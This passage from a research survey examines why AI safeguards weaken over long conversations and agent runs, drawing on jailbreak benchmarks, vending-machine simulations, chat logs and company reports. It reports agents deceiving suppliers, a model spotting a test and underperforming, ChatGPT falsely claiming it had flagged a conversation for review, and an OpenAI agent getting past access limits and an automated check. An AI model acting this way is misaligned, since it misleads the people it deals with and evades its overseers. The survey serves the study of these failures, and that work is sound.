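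Agents on very long tasks can also lose their instructions. When a run's text outgrows the context window, the software around the model has to discard or summarize older material. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes between the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can take in, and whether a system keeps information from one step to the next. A very long task can still fit into a short context if the software summarizes aggressively, at some risk to correctness. If a summary leaves out a rule such as "do not contact customers", the agent carries on without it.

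This kind of loss would produce a hazard that starts near zero and then rises. Suppose the software summarizes a run every 50 steps and each summary has a 5% chance of dropping a particular rule. The agent never breaks the rule while it still has it, but once the rule is dropped, the agent has a 2% chance of breaking it at each step. No run fails in the first 50 steps, about 3% fail by step 100, and about 35% fail by step 500. A researcher who extrapolated from the first 100 steps at a constant hazard would expect 15% by step 500, and one who stopped testing before the first summary would see no failures.

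These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. Chen and colleagues' first collection of 1,419 papers included only ten on why long-running agents fail, how reliable they are and how to oversee them, so they had to search specifically for more. Developers can still check directly for lost rules by comparing each summary with the list of standing instructions.

### Vending-Bench

The safety tests above stop after ten to 20 turns, while *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents in runs of up to 2,000 messages. The agent manages a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 in cash and paying a daily fee of $2. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Each model had five runs. It could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, but it could save notes and look them up later.

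Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, and many of these began to fail when the agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the expected delivery date, tried to stock them too early and misread the resulting error. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Agents rarely recovered, although one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that had given up resumed sales more than 800 messages later, after working out what had happened.

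Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down because their context had filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled, but Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. They concluded that growing input can't be the whole explanation.

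The evidence that agents' breakdowns are unrelated to their memory filling up is weaker than it looks. The correlation uses one average for each of nine models, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so a strong relationship is still possible. The human's sales are recorded as stopping on day 67 only because the test ended then. If agents that were still selling at the end were recorded the same way, some of their dates mark the end of the test rather than a breakdown. An agent also starts to lose its oldest messages once its memory is full, so a breakdown some weeks later could still be due to something it no longer saw.

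Backlund and Petersson also varied the size of the memory for GPT-4o mini and found that agents with larger memories did worse. This suggests that the amount of text in the context matters, even if the moment it fills up doesn't predict a breakdown. But they did only five runs per setting, and the results varied widely.

The breakdowns are no longer typical of the best models. Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the test with a harder version that lasts a full simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no signs of declining performance. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. The new version also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders, which may explain part of the improvement.

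Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes six year-long runs for each of three newer models. All three made large profits on average, but all three also deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol earned the most, averaging $14,428. A score based on money would not reveal this misbehavior, and *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

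Grok's written policy suggests another way length could matter. An agent that has recorded a dishonest rule can keep applying it for the rest of the run, so one bad early decision can lead to many later failures. Counting only first failures would miss the later ones.

Another weakness of long simulations is that the agent may realize it is in one. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the benchmark and recalled details of the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customer complaints as test questions. It also placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and finished 12th. Fable 5.2's behavior in the test may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real business. This problem could grow with length, because a longer run gives an agent more chances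 to notice that its world is artificial.

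## Why longer sessions fail more often

Most of the tests described so far found more failures in longer sessions, but this can have several causes. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during a session, so its chance of misbehaving in a given reply depends on the text it receives, which consists of the user's latest message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions. A longer session gives the model more chances to fail. A hostile user also learns more, because each reply shows what the model will accept. Finally, the earlier conversation may change how the model answers the same message, which is a history effect.

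The conversation's text causes changes in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. These changes can help explain how the conversation's history affects the model's behavior, but they are not a separate cause. Researchers can separate the explanations by holding some conditions constant.

| Experiment | What stays the same | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new session for every attempt | The model never sees earlier attempts | A history effect |
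| Hide the model's replies from the user | The number of attempts | Repetition alone, if the failures disappear |
| Send the same message after different histories | The latest message | More attempts and a better-informed user |
| Replay only the user's last few messages | The wording of those messages | A need for the earlier messages, once the later ones exist |
| Record activations during an ordinary session | Nothing | Nothing, without a further intervention |

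### Fifteen attempts against a model without memory

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) started a new session for every attack attempt. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a job such as reviewing code, drafting support replies or assessing a vendor. A second language model, the attacker, controls part of the input and tries to make the first model break a rule, for instance by approving vulnerable code. The attacker sees its earlier attempts, the replies and feedback from an automatic check, while the first model sees only the current input. The attacker stops after its first success or after 15 attempts.

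Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender in a total of 945 battles. In the first round, attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, their success rate rose to 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%. The difference matches 13 battles that the full paper no longer counts as successes.

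Every round was a new session, so these figures can't reflect models wearing down under pressure within a session. A constant hazard of 0.6% to 1.2% per round would produce the same 15-round rates (0.6% to 1.4% using the abstract's figures). The full paper also gives the number of successes by certain rounds, from which the average hazard in each period can be calculated.

| Rounds | Battles with no success yet | First successes | Hazard per round |
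|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 945 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2–3 | 942 | 32 | 1.7% |
| 4–5 | 910 | 13 | 0.7% |
| 6–10 | 897 | 37 | 0.8% |
| 11–15 | 860 | 23 | 0.5% |

The hazard was lowest in the first round, before the attacker had any feedback, and highest in the next two. The later decline is consistent with sorting, in which attacks on the easier scenarios succeed early and leave the harder ones, since four of the 21 scenarios account for 70 of the 108 successes and six produced none. The first-round hazard is also low partly because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds.

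### What the attacker learns

Jain and colleagues tested whether repetition was enough by running some battles in which the attacker could not see its earlier attempts or the replies. Attackers won none of these 36 battles, compared with 13 of 36 when they could see that information, although they had 15 attempts per battle in both cases. At least in the three scenarios tested, repetition alone was not enough, and the attacker had to learn from the replies.

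This result may not hold for every model or kind of user. In BLINDSPOT, a user who could not see the agent's replies still reached more than half the unsafe rate of a user who could, and Phi-3 Mini complied with many harmful requests when Topol simply repeated them.

Attack success also depended heavily on which model was attacking. Against the same three defenders, Claude won 16.8% of its battles, Gemini won 12.1% and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. A hazard measured with one simulated user therefore depends on the model playing that user as well as the model under test.

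Jain and colleagues also replayed the attackers' messages from 62 successful battles, in the same order, against all three defenders. The messages worked in 67% of trials against the original defender but only 12% against the other two, so most of what the attacker had learned was specific to one model. The third of replays that failed against the original defender show how much chance affects any one result.

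### Retries and restarts

A turn limit does not always limit the number of attempts. Some automated attackers can retry a message after a refusal or start a new conversation, so the published result may describe a five-turn attack even if the model had 50 chances to fail.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much this matters for five published attack methods, including Crescendo. They first ran each method as its developers designed it, with up to 50 interactions with the target model, and then with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. The table gives averages over four target models and 159 harmful objectives. The first two columns use each method's own judge, while the last counts a success only if three judges agree.

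| Method | Up to 50 interactions | At most 10 interactions | At most 10, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 32.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.2% |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 16.7% |

Allowing fewer attempts more than halved ActorBreaker's success rate but barely changed Crescendo's. When both the number of attempts and the judges were controlled, Crescendo rose from fourth place to first. Much of the apparent difference between methods therefore came from how many attempts each had and how generously a judge scored them.

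The budget test changed three limits at once, so it can't show whether retries, restarts or total interactions mattered most. It also can't separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of conversation history, because a retry within a conversation and a restart leave the model with different contexts. For estimating hazards, the test mainly shows that the denominator should include every reply the model produced, even those from abandoned conversations.

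### When history protects and when it harms

*Adaptive Adversaries* rules out an effect of conversation history only for its own setup, because real chatbots usually see the earlier conversation. Jain and colleagues therefore also gave the defending model a memory of earlier rounds. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% (31 of 54 battles) to 31.5% (17 of 54). Those instructions assumed a defender without memory, which may have put the attacker at a disadvantage. But when Jain and colleagues rewrote them for a continuing conversation, the rate fell further, to 14.8%.

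Most of the benefit came from one task, listing action items from a meeting, where memory reduced the attacker's successes from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In the other two scenarios combined, successes fell only from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36. Memory can evidently help a model resist repeated attacks, as the longer conversation may have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 in MultiTurnPSB, but this test doesn't show that memory usually helps.

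In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an effect of almost the same size in the opposite direction. Their test program, STAR, places a model in a role-play and pursues a harmful request for up to seven turns. It obtained forbidden replies from Llama 3 8B on 94% of the objectives in one public test set. When the researchers removed the conversation history, so that the model received each message on its own, the rate fell by 25.5 points to about 69%, nearly three-quarters of its original level.

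In Jain and colleagues' study, the defender could see the attacker's failed attempts and its own refusals, while STAR replaced refusals with neutral text before storing them. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so an earlier harmful reply or refusal can encourage another of the same kind. STAR's result shows the effect a history can have after an attacker has edited it, and it probably overstates the effect in a product that keeps the full conversation.

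Li and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the history and keeping the final message the same. Compliance fell when they shuffled the earlier scenes, cut some of them or inserted a refusal. This is the best of these designs for showing a history effect, because neither extra attempts nor a cleverer final message can explain the difference. Salmani and Lewis saw replies get worse while the user's messages looked safer, but the messages were still changing, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of history.

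But if the researchers chose histories that had already led to compliance, compliance would probably have dropped somewhat even if they had resent the same text, as it did in the replays by Jain and colleagues. Keeping only the last two scenes also produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, so more history did not always increase compliance.

### Replaying half of an attack

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested how much of a successful attack the model needs to see. They removed some of the user's messages from the beginning of an attack and sent the rest in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. They then looked for the shortest remaining sequence that reached the same score from the judge. In 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, this sequence averaged 51% of the user's messages, or about 2.5 of the five.

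Two-turn attacks averaged 73% with one attack method and 68% with another. An attack scored 50% if the final message alone was enough and 100% otherwise, so more than half of these attacks worked without the first message.

These results show that a five-turn attack often does not depend on five turns of accumulated history. The attacker may still have needed the early turns to work out what to ask later; as Wei and colleagues point out, recovering an attack is different from discovering it. The results also don't rule out a history effect, because the remaining messages still form a short conversation. The attacks had at most five turns, so the results can't be extended to the fiftieth turn of a conversation.

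The measure may also understate the importance of history. Suppose replaying all five messages succeeds 80% of the time and replaying any shorter sequence succeeds 25% of the time. If a researcher tries each length once, starting with the shortest, and records the first that works, the recorded length will average 58% of the messages. That is close to the results for attacks of three or more turns, even though the full history more than triples the chance of success in this example. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays, which would let researchers compare success rates at each length directly.

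### Refusal signals inside the model

Li and colleagues also looked at Llama 3 8B's activations during STAR conversations. Earlier research had found a direction in these activations associated with refusing. The projection of the activations onto this direction is high when the model is about to refuse and low when it is not.

When the researchers sent a harmful request directly, the value in the final layer was 2.35. In the STAR conversations, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. Li and colleagues describe this as a steady drift away from refusal, with abrupt shifts when the model takes on a role.

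About 94% of the total drop occurred between the direct request and the first turn of the role-play, so most of it reflects a difference between two messages, not the effect of a longer conversation. The next two turns reduced the value by only 0.05 and 0.09. Three turns are too few to show how the signal would behave over a long session.

Researchers cannot tell from the activations alone whether the drift caused the failures. Li and colleagues note that harmless technical discussions and creative writing also produce low refusal values, since there is nothing to refuse. A monitor that treated a low value as a warning would raise many false alarms. A researcher could test whether the drift causes the failures by restoring the refusal signal late in a conversation, leaving the text unchanged, and measuring whether the model starts refusing again.

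### A formula for a tipping point

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, try to derive the moment of failure from the mathematics of a language model. They start with an attention head, the component that lets a model combine information from earlier words. Each word is a vector, a list of numbers. The head averages the vectors of all the words so far, giving more weight to those with a larger dot product with the latest word. In their simplified model, the next word is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with this average.

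Suppose that the prompt is a single vector P, every acceptable word is a vector G and every unacceptable word is a vector B. After n acceptable words, the latest word is G, and the weighted average is proportional to:

exp(P·G) P + n exp(G·G) G

The model switches to unacceptable words when this average has a larger dot product with B than with G. Solving for n gives the tipping point, N:

N = [P·(G − B)] / [G·(B − G)] × exp((P − G)·G)

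A delayed switch happens only if the prompt favors acceptable words at first (P·G > P·B) and each acceptable word favors unacceptable ones (G·B > G·G). If the prompt favors unacceptable words, the first word is unacceptable. If the prompt and the acceptable words both favor acceptable words, the model never switches.

For example, if P·G is 0.6, P·B is 0.2, G·G is 1 and G·B is 1.1, then N is 2.7 and the model produces three acceptable words before an unacceptable one. By that point, the prompt's share of the attention has fallen from 100% to about 18%, because the acceptable words outnumber it. A small change in the vectors can move the tipping point a long way. If G·B is 1.02 instead of 1.1, N is 13.4 and the model produces 14 acceptable words first.

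The formula is exact only for this simplified head, which compares the word vectors directly, ignores word order and always picks the highest-scoring word. The formula also counts words within one reply, not turns. A real model has many heads in many layers and usually picks its words with some randomness.

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), Johnson and Huo treat a whole model as one effective attention head. They estimate the vectors for acceptable and unacceptable content by averaging the model's activations on six example phrases of each kind. They tested this version on six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, using three questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. In 16 of 18 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the model would switch immediately or later.

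Always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13 cases, only three fewer than this method. The difference could be due to chance, especially since the same questions recur across models. The method also struggles with negation. The vectors for "The Earth is not flat" and "The Earth is flat" are close together because the sentences share most of their words.

A later version, Johnson and Huo's *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), adds a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and gets 19 of 21 cases right. Its significance test compares this result with guessing correctly half the time, which is too easy a standard if most switches are immediate. Johnson and Huo had no access to the activations of the ten commercial chatbots they considered, so they could only compare published failure patterns with general features of the formula. None of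 these tests shows that the formula can predict the turn at which a modern chatbot will fail.

### Length or earlier bad replies?

In their most relevant test for long sessions, Johnson and Huo analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies to the 19 people in the *Delusional Spirals* collection of real conversations. They used a regression to estimate how the odds of an undesirable reply depended on the earlier conversation. The share of earlier content that was undesirable had an odds ratio of 4.7, and an undesirable message from the user just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7. The length of the conversation so far had an odds ratio of 1.04, which was not statistically significant.

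Johnson and Huo conclude that the results rule out explanations based on length alone, but the regression holds the share of earlier undesirable content constant. If long conversations accumulate such content and it makes further bad replies more likely, length would still matter, but the regression would attribute its effect to the content.

The large odds ratio for earlier content does not prove a history effect either. As in TAF-MED, bad replies can cluster because some conversations are riskier from the start, even if no reply influences another. Johnson and Huo also shuffled the labels within each conversation and found that bad replies clustered more than chance would predict. This test accounts for differences between conversations, but a user who stays on a difficult subject for twenty turns and then moves on could also produce such clusters.

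The result also does not fit the formula well. When the formula predicts a delayed switch, acceptable content itself brings the switch closer, so a longer run of good replies should increase the risk.

### Drift away from the assistant's persona

Another explanation is that a model slowly loses the character its developers trained it to have. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes the most common account of this to Li and others (2024), who suggested that a system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. The prompt loses influence in the same way in the simplified attention head above. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and others found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself.

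Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a way to measure this drift from a model's internal activations. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions both as themselves and in up to 275 other roles, such as a pirate, a ghost or a lawyer. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on the axis shows how close the model is to its usual persona.

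The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical discussions about AI. This difference between subjects suggests that length alone didn't cause the drift.

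The latest user message was the best predictor of the model's position on the axis. Its meaning explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that the model was mostly responding to what the user had just said, and that conversations drifted because users' messages became more personal or more probing. Lu and colleagues point out that those messages themselves depend on the earlier conversation, so the regression can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of what came before.

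Distance from the usual persona seems to make harmful replies more likely. Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen and the other two models a role, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The further a model's first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often its second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role still mattered, since a model playing a demon gave more harmful replies than one playing an angel at a similar distance.

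They also prevented the activations from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis, which reduced harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% with no loss on ability tests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the input text was the same with and without the intervention. It shows that a model's position on the axis affects its behavior, but not that long conversations alone move it away from the assistant end, and the attacks tested were not long conversations.

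Some drift also appears in much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far coding agents departed from their usual persona in 57 sessions, one of which ran for 9,643 steps. Some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed at all. The changes were mostly in the models' tone and how they described themselves, which are not safety failures.

In the same study, the amount of text did not seem to cause the drift. If it had, summarizing older messages should have moved the agents back toward their usual persona, but the average change across 169 summaries was close to zero. A single reminder of the intended persona largely restored it, so at least this kind of drift was easy to reverse without starting a new session.

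## What long sessions in real use have shown

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can fail in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. A spokesperson repeated this the next day, as reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. In that lawsuit, Maria and Matt Raine accused ChatGPT of assisting in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Helping people when they need it most* does not name the family.

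OpenAI gave an example but no rates. When a user first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline, but many messages later it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. This could happen without any degradation. If every reply had the same 1% chance of failure, the first failure would come at the 100th reply on average, and the transcript would look like a long stretch of good behavior followed by a breakdown. OpenAI sees far more conversations than outside researchers do, so its claim deserves some weight. But its statement doesn't compare replies to similar messages early and late in conversations, which is the evidence needed to support the claim.

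The Raine case can't fill this gap because the public has seen only part of the record. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI said the lawsuit quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

### Later figures from OpenAI

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI tested them on conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them, so the figure probably understates reliability in ordinary long conversations. But OpenAI did not define reliability, so the figure could refer to replies or to whole conversations. If 5% of replies fail independently, about 92% of fifty-turn conversations contain at least one failure, compared with 5% if the rate applies to whole conversations. OpenAI added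 that the safety of its new version of GPT-5 held up better over long conversations about self-harm, which implies that at least one earlier model's safety declined more as conversations grew.

The October post also gives figures as shares of all users and messages, which is rare in this field. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. These numbers measure how often people in distress write to ChatGPT, not how often it responds badly, and OpenAI did not break them down by conversation length. OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies in real traffic had fallen by 65% to 80%, but it did not give the starting rates, so a 65% drop could mean a fall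 from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported further gains in tests of long conversations. Safe responses improved by 50% in scenarios about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in scenarios about harm to others. The post again gives no baselines. But if the share of safe responses in the suicide and self-harm scenarios rose by half, it must have been two-thirds or less before the update, because a share can't exceed 100%. The model had therefore been failing in at least a third of those scenarios. OpenAI designed the scenarios to be hard, and the post doesn't link them to the earlier 95% figure.

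The same update gave ChatGPT short notes on safety-relevant context from a user's earlier conversations, because a request can look harmless without that context. For some people, a single conversation is too small a unit for measuring risk. One person whose logs appear in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* got a message from the chatbot that was meant to preserve its personality, and pasted it into one new conversation after another. Limiting the length of each conversation would have done little to interrupt that pattern.

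### A million words with one user

The longest single case with a published analysis is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. Over about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analyzed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, put the time spent at 300 hours.

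Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran parts of the transcripts through some of the publicly released classifiers that OpenAI had built with the MIT Media Lab to study users' emotional well-being. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

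These rates are very high, but they pool the whole sample, so they don't show whether the problem grew as the conversation went on. If ChatGPT had agreed unwaveringly in 85% of replies from the start, it would almost certainly have done so within the first three, and the conversation's length would not explain how the failures began. If the rate had instead climbed from 20% to nearly 100%, the conversation itself might have made the model more likely to agree, or Brooks's messages might have become harder to answer well. Running the classifiers on every message in order would show which pattern occurred. The sample also has no comparison group of ordinary conversations, where a chatbot may often agree with its user for good reasons.

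The analysis is stronger evidence about oversight. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the problem, but that their output was not connected to the rest of its safety process. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it replied that it had flagged the case for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. The company told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging breaks during long sessions.

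Adler recommended nudging users to end long chats and start new ones. Brooks came to reject the delusion with help from Google's Gemini, which had not taken part in the earlier conversation. This fits the idea that a fresh start helps. But Gemini is also a different model, and by then Brooks may have been ready to doubt what he had heard, so the episode can't isolate the effect of the conversation history.

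### Chat logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* covers more people and 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages, but the mean is about 82, so a small number of very long conversations hold most of the text. The participants were self-selected, and some had already appeared in news stories. The researchers also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. That is reasonable for a study describing delusional conversations, but it means nobody can use the collection to estimate how often long conversations become delusional.

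Conversations continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, a smaller difference than after romantic messages. For each message, the researchers predicted the number of messages still to come, holding constant the message's relative position in the conversation. If relative position means the fraction of the conversation already over, the method can't show that these messages prolonged the conversations. When two messages are each halfway through their conversations, the one with twice as many messages to come is in a conversation twice as long. The result would then mean only that declarations of romance tend to appear in long conversations.

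The study's figures on crises are easier to interpret because they give failures as a share of opportunities to fail. The researchers manually confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. A rate per opportunity doesn't rise merely because a conversation is long, so it would be a good measure for comparing early and late turns, but 69 messages are too few for that comparison.

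### The same messages with more history

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on transcripts from 18 of these participants, cut into extracts of up to 20 messages. For each user message, a model received the real conversation up to that point, and GPT-5.1 judged its reply. The new reply was never added to the history, so every model responded to a conversation containing another chatbot's replies. The results are therefore failure rates at given points in a conversation, not hazards.

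For GPT-5.4, Moore and colleagues also added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each extract. In extracts where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. This is the best evidence that earlier messages affect replies in real conversations, because the user's messages stayed the same while the amount of history changed.

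Some of the rise may still come from a change in the sample. Moore and colleagues kept a reply in the 350-message condition only if the conversation really had 350 earlier messages, but they kept every reply in the condition without extra history. The first condition therefore contains only extracts from deep inside long conversations, while the second also includes extracts from near the start. They published versions of the comparison that use a fixed set of extracts for two other measures, delusional replies and discouragement of violence, but not for self-harm. The self-harm extracts also come from only six people.

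The measure is also broad, since it counts any reply that doesn't discourage self-harm as a failure, even one that does nothing to encourage it. Without extra history, GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm in this test.

A longer history could also make a model worse only because it contains more bad replies to imitate. To check, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression that included both the number of extra messages and the share of earlier replies showing the same behavior. Each additional 100 messages was associated with about six points more relationship-affirming behavior, four points more delusional behavior and four points less discouragement of harm. Extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

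Johnson and Huo analyzed replies from the same 19 people's logs and found almost no effect of length once they accounted for earlier undesirable content. The two results are compatible because Johnson and Huo compared replies at different points in real conversations, where the users' messages also differ, while Moore and colleagues changed how much of a conversation the model could see. Moore and colleagues' design is better suited to isolating the effect of length, though the regression has the same shifting sample. The regression's straight-line estimate also can't continue much beyond the range tested, since at four points per 100 messages, 2,500 extra messages would raise any rate by 100 points.

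### A measured effect of choosing bad conversations

*DelusionEval* also gives a rough idea of how much a test's results can change when researchers choose conversations that went wrong. For each behavior, Moore and colleagues started with the tenth of extracts in which it was most frequent, and lowered this threshold when they had too few. They then ran GPT-4o, which had written about 64% of the original extracts, on the same conversations.

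| Behavior | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Affirming a relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | below 1% |

GPT-4o's rates were 42% to 46% lower than those in the transcripts. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had selected harmful conversations. The extracts with the most bad replies have so many partly by chance, so a second run tends to produce fewer.

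The way the conversations were selected may not explain the whole drop. The original chatbot could see the full conversation, and perhaps saved memories of earlier ones, while the model in the new run saw at most 20 messages. The new run also lacked ChatGPT's standing instructions, and at least some of the extracts came from other models. Moore and colleagues suggest that their test may therefore understate the problem in real products. Either way, the fair measure of progress since GPT-4o is the fall in delusional replies from 50.3% to 15.6%, not from 86.2%. This is because testing on conversations chosen this way could make even an unchanged model look much safer than it did in the original conversations.

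### A long-running agent inside OpenAI

The fullest company account of long agent sessions is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). It concerns an internal model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods and that had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use by its own staff, OpenAI saw misbehavior that its existing tests had missed.

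In one incident, a user told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task's documentation called for a public submission. The model followed the documentation and got around a restriction on outside access to submit the results. In another incident, an automated check blocked an action and the model found a way past it. According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped when they met such limits, while this one often kept trying, in one case for about an hour.

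OpenAI paused access to the model and drew two lessons about length. First, a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted, even if its behavior doesn't change during the run. Second, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. This is a history effect, and it would make the hazard rise as a run goes on, just as a summary that drops a rule would. Short tests would tend to miss both problems.

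OpenAI responded by writing new tests based on the incidents and training the model to remember instructions, which it says kept the model aligned through longer runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, not just single actions, and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

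The account gives no rates, so readers can't tell how much the training helped or how many sessions took place in the weeks with no recorded incidents. Several changes were made at once, so the lack of recorded incidents can't be credited to any one of them. OpenAI has the logs, so unlike journalists and outside researchers, it could count incidents per step and compare early steps with late ones.

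### How selection can produce a rising curve

Public reports of harm usually lack a denominator. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. This count shows that such crises happen, but estimating the risk would also require knowing how many people had conversations of similar length on similar subjects without a crisis, and how many crises journalists never heard about.

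Even complete logs can make conversations seem to grow riskier as they continue when they don't, because long sessions have different users and purposes from short ones. Suppose a company records 1,000 sessions. In 900 of them, people ask practical questions, and each reply has a constant 0.1% chance of failure. In the other 100, people discuss painful personal matters, and each reply has a constant 5% chance of failure. People with practical questions soon leave, while most of the others keep talking, and no one's decision to leave depends on whether a reply has failed.

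| Turn | Practical sessions still running | Personal sessions still running | Failure rate among running sessions | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 2 | 50 | 4.8% | 3.4% |

The failure rate rises eightfold and the hazard almost sixfold, although no session becomes riskier. In laboratory tests, where every conversation runs to the same length, a mixture of safe and fragile sessions lowers the average hazard. Here the safe sessions end faster than the fragile ones fail, so the average rises. Plotting the two groups separately would give two flat lines, but a company would need to know which group each session belongs to, and users rarely provide that information.

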